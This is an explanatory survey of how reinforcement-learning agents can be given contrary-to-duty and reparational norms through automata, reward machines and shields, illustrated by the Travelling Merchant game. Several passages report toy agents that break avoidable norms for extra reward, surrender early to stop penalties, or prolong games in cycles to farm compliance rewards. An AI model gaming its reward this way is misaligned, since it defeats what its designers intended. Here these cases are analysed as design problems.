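# What a learning agent should do after it breaks a norm: contrary-to-duty and reparational obligations in automaton-based norm enforcement

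## What is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and how are learning agents given norms?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by giving it a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, the agent learns to prefer the actions that bring a larger total reward. Researchers have used this method to train expert players of Go and StarCraft II, and it is popular for robots and self-driving cars. An agent that works among people is also subject to norms, which are rules of law, ethics or custom about what it ought to do, ought not to do or may do. The agent is physically able to break a norm, and the norm stays in force after it does.

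A designer therefore has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should do after failing to do so. The second task has received much less attention. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) notes that the literature on ethical reinforcement learning offers little for situations where compliance is impossible. Much of the direct work on the question comes from Emery Neufeld and a few colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna, as does the example that most of this work uses.

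The example is a small computer game, the Travelling Merchant, which Neufeld (2023) describes in full in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A merchant crosses a forest of square cells to reach a market on the far side. It can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks, pick up what it has extracted, and carry the goods to the market. It earns rewards for gathering goods and for delivering them. In some cells bandits attack. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by unloading its goods for the bandits. It can also try to flee, but in this version that always fails. It cannot step straight back into the cell it has just left, so it has to keep going whatever it meets. A merchant trained only on reward takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through.

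Neufeld then puts the merchant under three "pacifist" norms:

1. The merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
2. If it is in a dangerous area and under attack, it must negotiate.
3. When it is under attack, unloading its goods counts as negotiating.

The third is a constitutive norm, which defines a term that other norms use, so only the first two require anything of the merchant. On the map in Neufeld's 2024 article, the merchant has to break norm 1 because it cannot reach the market without crossing a dangerous area. A second dangerous area lies on a more profitable route, which it can avoid. The merchant should unload in the first area and stay out of the second. If it fights in the first area, or unloads there and then enters the second for the extra goods, it does wrong in a way it could have avoided.

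### Duties that begin with a violation

Logicians write $O(a)$ for "it is obligatory that $a$". A prohibition is an obligation of the opposite, so "it is forbidden that $a$" becomes $O(\neg a)$. Most norms depend on circumstances and are written as conditional obligations, $O(a \mid b)$, which means that $a$ is obligatory when $b$ holds. An agent violates $O(a \mid b)$ whenever $b$ is true and $a$ is not, so it cannot violate the norm if $b$ never becomes true.

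A contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation comes into force because the agent has violated another obligation, called the primary obligation. If the primary obligation is $O(p \mid q)$, the CTD obligation has the form $O(r \mid \neg p \wedge q)$, which applies if $q$ held and $p$ did not. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), from outside the Vienna group, gives an everyday example. A care robot ought to keep the medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, the robot ought to place an order next. Norm 2 of the pacifist merchant is also a CTD obligation, but its trigger is slightly narrower because the merchant must be under attack as well as in the wrong place. A merchant in a dangerous cell with no bandits nearby has broken norm 1 but has no secondary duty.

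A reparational obligation is a CTD obligation whose fulfilment is meant to compensate for the violation that triggered it. Such obligations are common in commercial contracts. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) lists duties to inform the other party of a delay, make good the damage, replace defective goods and pay penalties. Many other CTD obligations repair nothing, and Neufeld's dissertation distinguishes compensatory from sub-ideal cases. In a compensatory case, fulfilling the second duty makes up for breaking the first, so in theory the agent may break the first as often as it likes, provided it always fulfils the second. In a sub-ideal case, the agent should break the primary obligation only when it has no choice, and obeying the secondary one means only that it has violated one norm instead of two.

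The merchant's norms can be read in two ways, which can lead to different routes. If handing over the goods compensates for being in a dangerous area, the merchant may enter dangerous areas as long as it has goods to hand over. If not, it should avoid them whenever there is another route. Neufeld's later experiments adopt the second reading, which is harder to teach.

It is less clear how fully compensation makes up for a violation. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that a situation in which the agent has compensated for a violation is still legal, but less ideal than one with no violation. On that view, a merchant that goes through the forest and compensates for it has acted lawfully, but less well than if it had gone round. A designer who wants this distinction has to rank compliance above compensated violation, which a rule that treats unloading as fully making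 up for the violation does not do.

A CTD obligation responds to a violation, whereas an exception means that no violation has occurred. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, warn against treating the first as the second, using a stock example about holiday cottages. There must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. If this pair is restated as "there may be a fence if it is white", the owner of a white fence has done nothing wrong. Under the original pair, the owner has still broken the rule against fences, and making the fence white is only the least they can do to set things right. The same example also contains a real exception, which allows a cottage by the sea to have a fence.

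### Chisholm's neighbours and Forrester's murderer

Philosophers noticed decades ago that such duties are hard to formalise. Roderick Chisholm's example of 1963 has four sentences:

1. A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

In English these are consistent, and none follows from the others. The difficulty arises in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation. It counts $p$ as obligatory when $p$ is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where everything is as it should be. It follows that obligations cannot contradict each other, so $O(p)$ excludes $O(\neg p)$. It also follows that if $p$ logically implies $q$, then $O(p)$ yields $O(q)$.

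Let $g$ mean "he goes" and $t$ mean "he tells them". The natural translation of the four sentences is $O(g)$, $O(g \to t)$, $\neg g \to O(\neg t)$ and $\neg g$. The first two give $O(t)$, since he both goes and tells them in every ideal world. The last two give $O(\neg t)$, which contradicts $O(t)$ even though the original sentences seem consistent. Changing the translation of the second or third sentence can remove the contradiction, but it makes that sentence redundant. If the second becomes $g \to O(t)$, it follows from the fourth, because he does not go. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$, it follows from the first.

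The clash arises because there are two ways to derive an unconditional duty from a conditional one. Deontic detachment derives $O(a)$ from $O(a \mid b)$ and $O(b)$. In the example, the man ought to go, so he ought to tell them he is coming. Factual detachment derives $O(a)$ from $O(a \mid b)$ and the fact $b$. The man is not going, so he ought not to tell them he is coming. For an agent in the middle of acting, factual detachment is the better guide, because the man is staying at home and a message that he is on his way would only mislead them.

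James Forrester's 1984 example, the gentle murder, is shorter and in a way worse. It has three premises: you ought not to murder; if you do murder, you ought to murder gently; and you do murder. The intended conclusion is that you ought to murder gently. But murdering gently logically entails murdering, so the obligation to murder gently yields an obligation to murder, which contradicts the first premise. Hatschka and colleagues point out that the white fence example fails in the same way, because a white fence is a fence.

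Calegari and colleagues trace the failure to the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. Their example is a town that forbids dogs, requires a fence wherever there is a dog, and otherwise forbids fences. No ideal world contains a dog, so none contains a fence, and a duty to have a fence can never be true in all of them. Capturing the town council's intent requires at least three levels, from best to worst: no dog, a dog behind a fence, and a dog with no fence. The two-way division puts the last two together. The merchant's case also has three levels, with going round best, entering and unloading second, and entering and fighting worst. Logicians introduced the conditional form $O(a \mid b)$ largely to handle such cases, and the papers on learning agents mostly write their norms in it.

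### How the agent learns, and why it breaks norms

To guide a learning agent, a norm has to change the agent's rewards or its choice of actions. The standard model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability $Pr(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

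A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Its value from state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a small version of the merchant game from *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), the agent receives 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each item sold. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ore extracted two steps from now and sold ten steps from now is worth $50 \times 0.9^2 + 100 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 75 points at present. A penalty ten steps ahead shrinks in the same proportion as the sale reward.

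The merchant starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards. Q-learning, the method in most of these papers, lets it manage without them. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its current estimate of the discounted total that follows if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts well afterwards. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

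The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every entry starts at zero. The first time the merchant extracts ore, for 50 points, the entry for extracting in that cell rises to 25. The next time it walks into the cell, the entry for that walk rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 25 = 11.25$, although the walk itself earned nothing. Over thousands of games, such corrections carry the value of rewards and penalties back along the paths that led to them.

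The agent can fill in the table only by trying actions. A common rule has it take a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action that currently looks best otherwise. An agent in training will therefore break norms routinely. If a norm is given only as a penalty, the agent has to enter a dangerous cell and incur the penalty at least once to learn that the cell is dangerous.

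Violations can continue after training for other reasons, including chance. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent has a duty to make it at least 70 per cent likely that it next reaches a checkpoint, but it may still slip north towards a playground. If it does, it acquires a contrary-to-duty obligation to head back to the start and try again. Improving the policy can't remove the chance of slipping, which is part of the environment.

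Norms can also conflict. In an example from Neufeld's dissertation, someone ought to be at work and ought to be at their mother's birthday party at the same hour. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, call such cases dilemmas and note that no policy then does as well as possible on every norm at once. The norms have to be ranked before "the best available policy" has a definite meaning.

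The hardest situation is normative deadlock, in which every available action violates at least one norm. The merchant is in deadlock as soon as it stands in the unavoidable dangerous area. Whatever it does next, it breaks norm 1, and it can only choose whether to break norm 2 as well. Neufeld's 2024 article also describes a self-driving car that comes to a private road at the end of a one-way street, where it may neither drive on nor reverse. The car could have avoided the deadlock by taking a better route several turns earlier, but the merchant had no such option. Ideally, a method for handling norms should plan around avoidable deadlocks and pick the least bad action in unavoidable ones.

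Breaking the norm sometimes also brings the agent more reward. The second dangerous area lies on the route with the higher reward, and an agent that maximises reward will take that route if the penalty is smaller than the gain.

### From a norm to an automaton

Norms concern things like danger and negotiation, which the bare states of an MDP don't describe. A labelled MDP adds a labelling function that gives, for each state, the set of simple statements true there, such as "at danger", "attacked" or "has ore". Neufeld and colleagues add the agent's current action to this set, because norms often require or forbid an action whatever state results from it. Norm 2, for example, would make little sense without the label "unload". A game then produces a trace, which is a sequence of label sets, one for each step.

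Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a language for statements about such sequences. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Next* $\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the following step. *Eventually* $\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at this step or a later one, and *always* $\varphi$ means that it holds at every step from now to the end. $\varphi$ *until* $\psi$ means that $\psi$ comes true at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that. $\varphi$ *releases* $\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds up to and including the step at which $\varphi$ comes true, or to the end if $\varphi$ never does.

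In this language, norm 1 becomes "always not at danger". Norms 2 and 3 together become "always, if at danger and attacked, then unload". These formulas describe the traces in which the agent has not broken the norm, but they are not themselves obligations. Governatori insists that breaking an ordinary constraint results in an inconsistency, whereas breaking a norm results in a violation, which a system of norms can then regulate. We can also write a formula for the opposite case, "eventually at danger and attacked and not unload", which is true exactly when the merchant has broken norm 2. Neufeld and colleagues build on formulas of this second kind, which they call violation specifications.

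For any LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that checks it. A DFA has a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, and some of them marked as final. It also has a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. The inputs here are the label sets. The automaton starts in its initial state, reads the trace one step at a time, and accepts the trace if it is in a final state when the trace ends. It accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. For "always not at danger" two states are enough:

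| Present state | Step without "at danger" | Step with "at danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (initial, final) | Clean | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton serves as a memory. An MDP state records which cell the agent is in and what it carries, but perhaps not whether it came through a dangerous area ten steps earlier. A reward for never having been in danger depends on that history, so it does not fit into an ordinary MDP. The product construction solves this by joining the environment and the automaton into one larger MDP, whose states are pairs such as (market, clean) or (market, broken). When the merchant acts, the environment moves with its usual probabilities and the automaton moves according to the labels. If there are several norms, each has its own automaton, and each product state records the position of every automaton. Each added norm can multiply the number of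 product states by the number of states in its automaton.

Q-learning needs no changes to work on the product. Its table has separate rows for (market, clean) and (market, broken), so the agent can learn different behavior before and after a violation. Older results by Bacchus, Brafman and their colleagues guarantee that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original problem with its history-dependent rewards.

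*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) combines these parts into the technique that much of the later work modifies. The technique is named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The agent learns from one set of features of the world, an outside authority writes LTLf specifications over a different set, and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. In the Vienna group's version, which Neufeld et al. (2026) summarise, each formula instead describes a way of breaking a norm and carries a numerical punishment.

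Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a closely related device, the reward machine, in 2018. Like a DFA, it is a finite-state machine that reads labels, but it outputs a reward on every transition instead of a verdict at the end. The reward for an event can therefore depend on what came before it. Any DFA can be turned into a simple reward machine by attaching numbers to its transitions.

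For the merchant, one could assign −10 to the move from "clean" to "broken" in the table above and 0 to every other move. The merchant then loses ten points when it enters the first dangerous area. After that, the machine gives 0 at every step, whether the merchant unloads, fights or enters the second dangerous area, because "broken" is a sink state, which the machine can never leave.

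## Why does an automaton often stop guiding the agent after a violation?

The automaton for "always not at danger" encodes only norm 1. Adding norm 2 to the formula doesn't fix this, because the longer formula is equivalent to the shorter one and gives the same automaton.

### The primary norm absorbs the contrary-to-duty norm

Write $d$ for "at danger", $k$ for "attacked" and $u$ for "unload", so that norm 1 is "always $\neg d$" and norm 2 is "always $(d \wedge k) \to u$". Take any trace that satisfies norm 1. At every step $d$ is false, so $d \wedge k$ is false too, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever its "then" part is. The trace therefore satisfies norm 2 as well, which gives:

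$$\text{always } \neg d \;\wedge\; \text{always } ((d \wedge k) \to u) \;\equiv\; \text{always } \neg d$$

Equivalent formulas have the same smallest automaton. Here it has two states, "clean" and "broken", and is the same whether or not the designer wrote norm 2.

We can see where norm 2 gets lost by running a separate automaton for each norm, side by side. The pair can reach three combinations: "neither broken", "norm 1 broken" and "both broken". (The merchant can't break norm 2 alone, because it has to be in danger to do so.) A merchant that unloads stays in "norm 1 broken", and one that fights moves to "both broken". Only "neither broken" satisfies the combined formula, and no input leads back to it. Neither of the other two combinations can therefore lead to acceptance, so the standard procedure for minimizing an automaton merges them into one sink.

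In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved the general version in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They asked whether existing tools for safe reinforcement learning, which take temporal-logic formulas as input, could also enforce norms. They first ruled out the most direct translation, a temporal operator that means "$p$ is obligatory when $q$" and is true of exactly the paths that comply. The negation of an obligation is a permission, and since nobody can violate a permission, every path complies with it. A path that complies with the obligation would therefore make both the operator and its negation true, which is a contradiction. The remaining option is to write a formula that describes the compliant paths, as the formulas for the merchant's norms do. They call such a formula a compliance specification.

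Compliance can mean two things when there is a contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation. A path is fully compliant if it breaks no obligation. It is weakly compliant if, for every obligation it breaks, it complies with the CTD obligation attached to that one. Under full compliance the CTD obligation never applies, because only breaking the primary obligation triggers it.

Under weak compliance, by contrast, the primary obligation makes no difference. If a path never breaks it, the CTD obligation never comes into force, so the path trivially complies with the CTD obligation. If a path breaks the primary obligation, it must comply with the CTD obligation to be weakly compliant. Complying with the CTD obligation is therefore necessary and sufficient for weak compliance. This result assumes that no other norm depends on the primary obligation and that the CTD obligation has no CTD obligation of its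 own.

In a sub-ideal case such as the gentle murder, neither specification gives the right behaviour. The full specification amounts to "never murder" and gives a murderer no guidance. The weak specification allows any number of murders as long as they are gentle. Neufeld and colleagues accept weak compliance for legal compensation, where paying does settle the matter.

They then tried both on the merchant. Their algorithm uses a theorem prover to check, for every possible set of labels, whether a state with those labels breaks a norm, and then builds a formula that keeps the agent out of the states that do. Another step describes actions by the labels before and after them. The running time is exponential, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training. It worked well on a rule against deforestation that made an exception for the first piece of wood. The best path under the resulting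 formula brought exactly one piece to market.

For the pacifist norms, the algorithm returned four clauses that together reduce to "always not at danger". The merchant could not leave the area around its home because the way to the market led through danger. The team then deleted norm 1 to get weak compliance, and the best path ran through both dangerous areas. The normative supervisor, a module that reasons about the norms at each step, did produce the intended behaviour.

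The merchant example is an illustration, not a training result. The shielding tool the team wanted to use was still under development, so they picked the best compliant paths by hand. The two propositions don't depend on how an agent learns, and their proofs are short and easy to check.

Neufeld's dissertation traces the problem to temporal logic, where a formula separates the paths that satisfy it from those that don't but doesn't measure how badly a path fails. The formula is therefore no help in any normative deadlock. The dissertation also reports a more drastic objection. If we read "$p$ is obligatory" as "always $p$", it implies that $p$ is true now. When the agent fails to do $p$, we get a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic, including that the agent may do as it likes. That objection applies to a system that uses the formula as a premise. An automaton that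 only checks traces derives nothing from the contradiction and moves to its sink, but the agent may end up with just as little guidance.

### Four designs, one merchant in trouble

How much guidance is left after a violation depends on what the designer connects to the automaton. Suppose the merchant is in the unavoidable dangerous area, under attack, with two pieces of ore. It can fight and keep the ore, which will sell for 200 points, or unload and lose it. Later it can go around the second dangerous area or cut through it. The second area has no bandits this time, and a rock beyond it holds ore that brings 150 points, 50 for extracting it and 100 for selling it. Every course takes six more steps, and $\gamma$ is 1, so later points count in full.

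The merchant ought to unload and then go round. The table shows the value of each course from this point on if the automaton for "always not at danger" is already in its sink state.

| Course | Task reward | Probability of satisfying the formula | Total with a one-off penalty, already paid | Total with −10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, cut through | 350 | 0 | 350 | 290 |
| Fight, go round | 200 | 0 | 200 | 140 |
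| Unload, cut through | 150 | 0 | 150 | 90 |
| Unload, go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

Many safe-learning methods look for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, which means the one most likely to end in an accepting state of the product of environment and automaton. This works well before a violation. For example, the method picks a road with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the merchant out of danger over one with a 60 per cent chance. After a violation, the automaton is in the sink, where the probability of satisfying the formula is 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, and the choice depends on how the method breaks ties. If it breaks them by task reward, the merchant fights and cuts through.

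On this map the guidance can disappear even before a violation. In the 2024 experiments on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues made the merchant keep moving towards the market. Under that rule, the probability of satisfying "always not at danger" is 0 from the first step.

The next design is the simple reward machine for norm 1, which applies a single penalty when the merchant enters the sink. This gives the merchant a reason to avoid danger where it can. After the violation, the penalty has already been applied, so the four courses differ only in task reward, and the merchant fights because that earns the most. Raising the penalty from 10 points to 10,000 would not change this choice.

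Charging the penalty at every step in the sink takes the same 60 points from each course, so their order doesn't change. Neufeld and colleagues describe this problem in their own method. They note that if the automaton stayed in its sink and issued a penalty at every step, their merchant would have ignored norm 1 at the second dangerous area, since it would be "punished either way" after the first violation. They state this as a consequence of the design and don't report a run to test it. They avoid the problem by resetting the automaton after a violation.

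A penalty per step does affect the merchant's choice if the merchant can control how long the game lasts. Suppose the penalty is 100 points per step, and the merchant can surrender, which ends the game after one step with a fine of 50. Surrendering then gives a score of $-100 - 50 = -150$. The most profitable way of carrying on, which is to fight and cut through, gives $350 - 600 = -250$. So the merchant surrenders to stop the penalties, regardless of what the norms require.

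This early exit is only a calculated result, but Neufeld and colleagues saw the opposite effect in experiments. When they rewarded an agent at every step for compliance, it prolonged the game to collect more rewards and got stuck in cycles. In their worked example, a merchant can gain by staying in the dangerous area and making fifteen failed attempts to flee.

### What a shield does when it is too late

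A shield is a separate component that limits the agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes one by treating the automaton and a simplified model of the environment as a game. The environment moves, the system responds, and the system wins if it never visits an unsafe state. The states from which it can always win form the winning region. The shield keeps the system inside this region, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice.

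When a merchant's automaton is in the sink, the merchant is outside the winning region and no action leads back in, so the list of safe actions is empty. The guarantee doesn't cover this situation anyway, because according to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), classical shields keep a system safe if it starts in a safe state.

Shields for environments with chance have to allow some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give each action $a$ a value $val(a)$, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. The smallest of these values in a state is $optval$. The shield allows $a$ if

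$$\delta \cdot val(a) \leq optval$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a safest action that carries a 10 per cent risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 20 per cent. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do.

If the automaton records the violation permanently, every action in the sink has a value of 1. The condition becomes $\delta \leq 1$, which always holds, so the shield allows every action, including fighting. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a version that compares chances of avoiding harm. An action's chance must be at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best available one. In the sink every action's chance is 0, so every action passes again.

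A fixed limit has the opposite effect. A shield that blocks any action with a risk above 5 per cent blocks every action in the sink. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed limit, but if no action is safe enough, its shield allows those close to the safest one. This fallback helps when some actions are safer than others, but all actions in the sink are equally risky, so it allows everything there too.

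A shield can still give some of this guidance if it has no memory of the violation. Jansen and colleagues define unsafety by a set of states in the environment model. If that set contains only the dangerous cells, the merchant returns to a safe state when it leaves the first area, and the shield can steer it away from the second. The shield still wouldn't help during the attack, because the merchant remains in a dangerous cell whether it fights or unloads, and both actions get the value 1.

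### When a violation really is final

Safety tools have good reason to use sinks, because Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety specification as one where every failing trace has an opening stretch that no continuation can put right. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Once it has gone over, the driver has no choices left, so treating all later states as equal loses nothing. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "always no collision" as its example of a safety property. A sink is adequate for that rule if a collision ends the run or a human operator takes over immediately.

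The same paper by Alshiekh and colleagues lists never jumping a red light and never exceeding the speed limit as safety requirements. A car that has jumped a red light is still moving, and it matters whether it stops at the next one, so a sink is the wrong model for these rules unless something stops the car after the first offence.

If every training game ends at the first violation, the agent has to stop there in use too. The merchant never acts in the "broken" state during training, so its Q-table entries for that state keep their starting values. If the finished agent carries on after a violation, it will choose actions from those untrained entries.

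Even a very good agent can reach the sink, because some violations are unavoidable, like the first one in the merchant's game. A low rate of failure also adds up with enough use. Jansen and colleagues suggest limiting an autonomous taxi's probability of collision to 0.5 per cent. If that limit applies to each journey, a taxi at the limit would have about five collisions in a thousand journeys, and a passenger would want it to behave sensibly after each of them.

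A sink with a one-off penalty is lenient, because the agent is penalized for the first violation but not for any later ones. It can still seem attractively strict, because the automaton never leaves the sink after a violation.

Finite automata don't have to behave this way. Suppose the designer keeps a separate automaton for each norm, and the agent loses 10 points when the automaton for norm 1 enters its sink and 250 when the one for norm 2 does. The merchant under attack has already lost the 10 points but has not yet broken norm 2. If it fights and cuts through, it now gets $350 - 250 = 100$ points, while unloading and cutting through gets 150. So it unloads, as it should. It still cuts through the second area, because the automaton for norm 1 is already in its sink and can't register another violation.

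This can also be fixed by having the automaton for norm 1 return to "clean" when the merchant leaves a dangerous area, and deducting 160 points for each new entry. Unloading and going round is still worth 0, but unloading and cutting through is now worth −10, fighting and going round −50, and fighting and cutting through −60. The merchant now does best by following its norms. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) also resets its automata, so that the penalties stop once the agent ends a violation and the automaton can detect the next one.

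## How can a duty to repair a violation be written down?

Resetting an automaton lets it register the next violation, but also erases its record of the last one. Losing that record is harmless unless the merchant still owes something after leaving the area. Suppose part of the forest is closed, and a merchant who enters it must pay the warden for the damage within three steps. The automaton then has to track the debt and the time left to pay it.

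Only some rules about what follows a violation require the violator to repair it. A rule that merchants in the closed part must keep to the path only makes a bad situation less bad, since a merchant on the path is still trespassing. The rule about paying for the damage is a reparation, because the payment is meant to make up for the entry. If the warden confiscates the merchant's ore, that is only a sanction, because the merchant doesn't have to do anything and so can't fail to comply.

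A fine can be a reparation or only a sanction, depending on how the authority collects it. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, compare a customer who must pay a fine for settling a bill late with one whose bank blocks the account when the balance turns negative. The late payer has a new duty and may break that too, so the authority may need another deadline and sanction. Blocking the account creates no new duty. A penalty in a learning agent's reward works the same way, since the agent can't refuse it. A reparation also needs a state in which the agent owes something and an action that settles the debt.

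### Chains of obligations

In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) write a duty and its repair as a single norm, using the operator ⊗. In the chain $a \otimes b \otimes c$, the first duty is $a$. If $a$ fails, $b$ becomes due as its repair, and if $b$ also fails, $c$ becomes due. An ordinary "or" would lose this order, because in classical logic "$a$, or else if not $a$ then $b$" is equivalent to "$a$ or $b$", which treats both options alike.

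Legislators often write the duty and its repair in different places, so the system has rules for combining them. The expression $\Gamma \vdash_O A$ means that $A$ is obligatory in circumstances $\Gamma$. The main rule takes the two norms above the line and derives the one below:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash_O A \otimes B_1 \otimes \dots \otimes B_n \otimes C \qquad \Delta, \neg B_1, \dots, \neg B_n \vdash_O D}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash_O A \otimes B_1 \otimes \dots \otimes B_n \otimes D}$$

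The second norm requires $D$ when every $B$ has failed, so $D$ comes right after them in the chain. $A$ and $C$ can be missing. In the simplest case, "do not enter" and "if you have entered, pay" combine into $\neg enter \otimes pay$. A third norm, "if you have entered and not paid, give up your goods", extends the chain by one link. If two norms require different repairs for the same violation, the rule produces two chains, and the violator owes both repairs.

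Another rule deals with repairs that contradict each other:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash_O A \otimes B \otimes C \qquad \Delta \vdash_O A \otimes \neg B \otimes D}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash_O A \otimes C}$$

Here $B$ repairs the violation of $A$ under one norm and $\neg B$ repairs it under the other. Governatori and Rotolo treat the two repairs as cancelling each other out. If the chains contain nothing else, only $A$ is left, which they describe as a perhaps bizarre way of restating that $A$ is obligatory. This keeps the logic consistent, but it gives no new information to a merchant that has already entered when it should not have.

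Finally, the system deletes any norm that a longer chain already contains. Once it has $\neg enter \otimes pay$, the separate norm "if you have entered, pay" is redundant. The system has to finish combining norms before it deletes any, because it may still need a redundant norm to derive another chain.

A situation is then ideal if the first duty in the chain is fulfilled, sub-ideal if that duty is violated but fulfilling a later one compensates for the violation, and non-ideal if every duty in the chain is violated. Neufeld's dissertation instead uses "sub-ideal" for cases where obeying the second duty does not compensate for violating the first.

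The grade depends on whether the norms have been combined. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that must pay with 5 per cent interest, and failing that with 10 per cent. A customer who misses the first two and pays with 10 per cent interest has broken two rules if the three are separate. If they form one chain, the customer has complied with the contract, which the paper takes to be the right legal answer. However, the three grades don't separate this customer from one who paid with 5 per cent interest. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding a degree of violation but leave it to future work.

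A repair is required only if the duty before it was in force. Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with an Australian law that forbids credit business without a licence, with a penalty of 2,000 penalty units. They write it as $\neg credit \otimes penalty$ and add a stronger rule that permits licensed firms to give credit. A licensed firm that gives credit owes no penalty, because the prohibition never applied to it. An unlicensed firm that gives credit and pays the penalty has violated the prohibition and compensated for it.

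It is harder to accept that everything the operator joins is compensation. The combining rule turns any duty that depends on a violation into a repair of that violation. For example, it turns the gentle murder into $\neg kill \otimes gently$, so a gentle murderer gets the same grade as a customer who pays interest. The Australian law also sets a criminal penalty of two years in prison, and few people would call serving it compliance. Governatori and Rotolo defend their reading from the point of view of the person bound by the norm, who can do as required or accept the sanction, though they add that the two options are not on the same level. Their reading works for many contracts, but for norms that only limit harm, the designer should keep the two duties separate.

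*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) later showed that a substantial fragment of this logic translates into classical modal logic, which has an operator for obligation but no chains. In that fragment, ⊗ is a convenient way to write norms that the simpler logic can also express.

### Repairs in contracts

Contracts raise the same problem in a practical form, because the parties expect that some clauses will be broken. Governatori and Milosevic, in *Dealing with contract violations*, map the formalism for contrary-to-duty obligations onto a language for specifying contracts. Prisacariu and Schneider, in *A Formal Language for Electronic Contracts*, build the repair into the clause itself:

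$$O_\varphi(\alpha) = O(\alpha) \wedge [\overline{\alpha}]\,\varphi \qquad\qquad F_\varphi(\alpha) = F(\alpha) \wedge [\alpha]\,\varphi$$

The notation $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ must hold after action $\alpha$, and $\overline{\alpha}$ means doing something other than $\alpha$. The first clause is a duty to do $\alpha$, with $\varphi$ as the repair if the party does something else. The second is a prohibition on $\alpha$, with $\varphi$ as the repair if the party does it anyway. The repair can be any clause, including one with its own repair, so clauses can be nested.

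Their example is a contract for internet access. When traffic is high, the client must either pay $x$ dollars immediately or notify the provider that it will pay later. A client who delays must lower its traffic immediately and later pay $2x$. If it doesn't lower the traffic, it must pay $3x$. The contract allows the client to delay, so only the $3x$ payment repairs a violation. An agent that saw only the amounts couldn't tell which payment was the repair.

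*Contract Automata* (Azzopardi, Pace, Schapachnik and Schneider, 2016) turns contracts of this kind into automata. Each state lists the duties and permissions in force, and the parties' actions move the automaton from state to state. The automaton has a transition for every possible set of actions, so it never prevents anyone from doing anything. Each transition has a mark for each party, which shows whether that party complied, committed a violation that cannot be repaired, or committed one that leads to a reparation state. Other duties are in force in a reparation state, so the party at fault still has obligations, which it would not have in a "broken" sink state.

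*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) builds one automaton for a contract and another for its reparation, and moves from the first to the second as soon as the contract is violated. When one contract just follows another, the move happens once the first is satisfied. Because the first contract no longer applies after the move, a duty that should still hold after it is violated has to be repeated in the reparation.

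Not every formal system for obligation includes a duty to repair a violation. *Obligation-Producing Actions*, a June 2026 paper on how actions create and end obligations, leaves explicit violations and the duties they trigger to future work.

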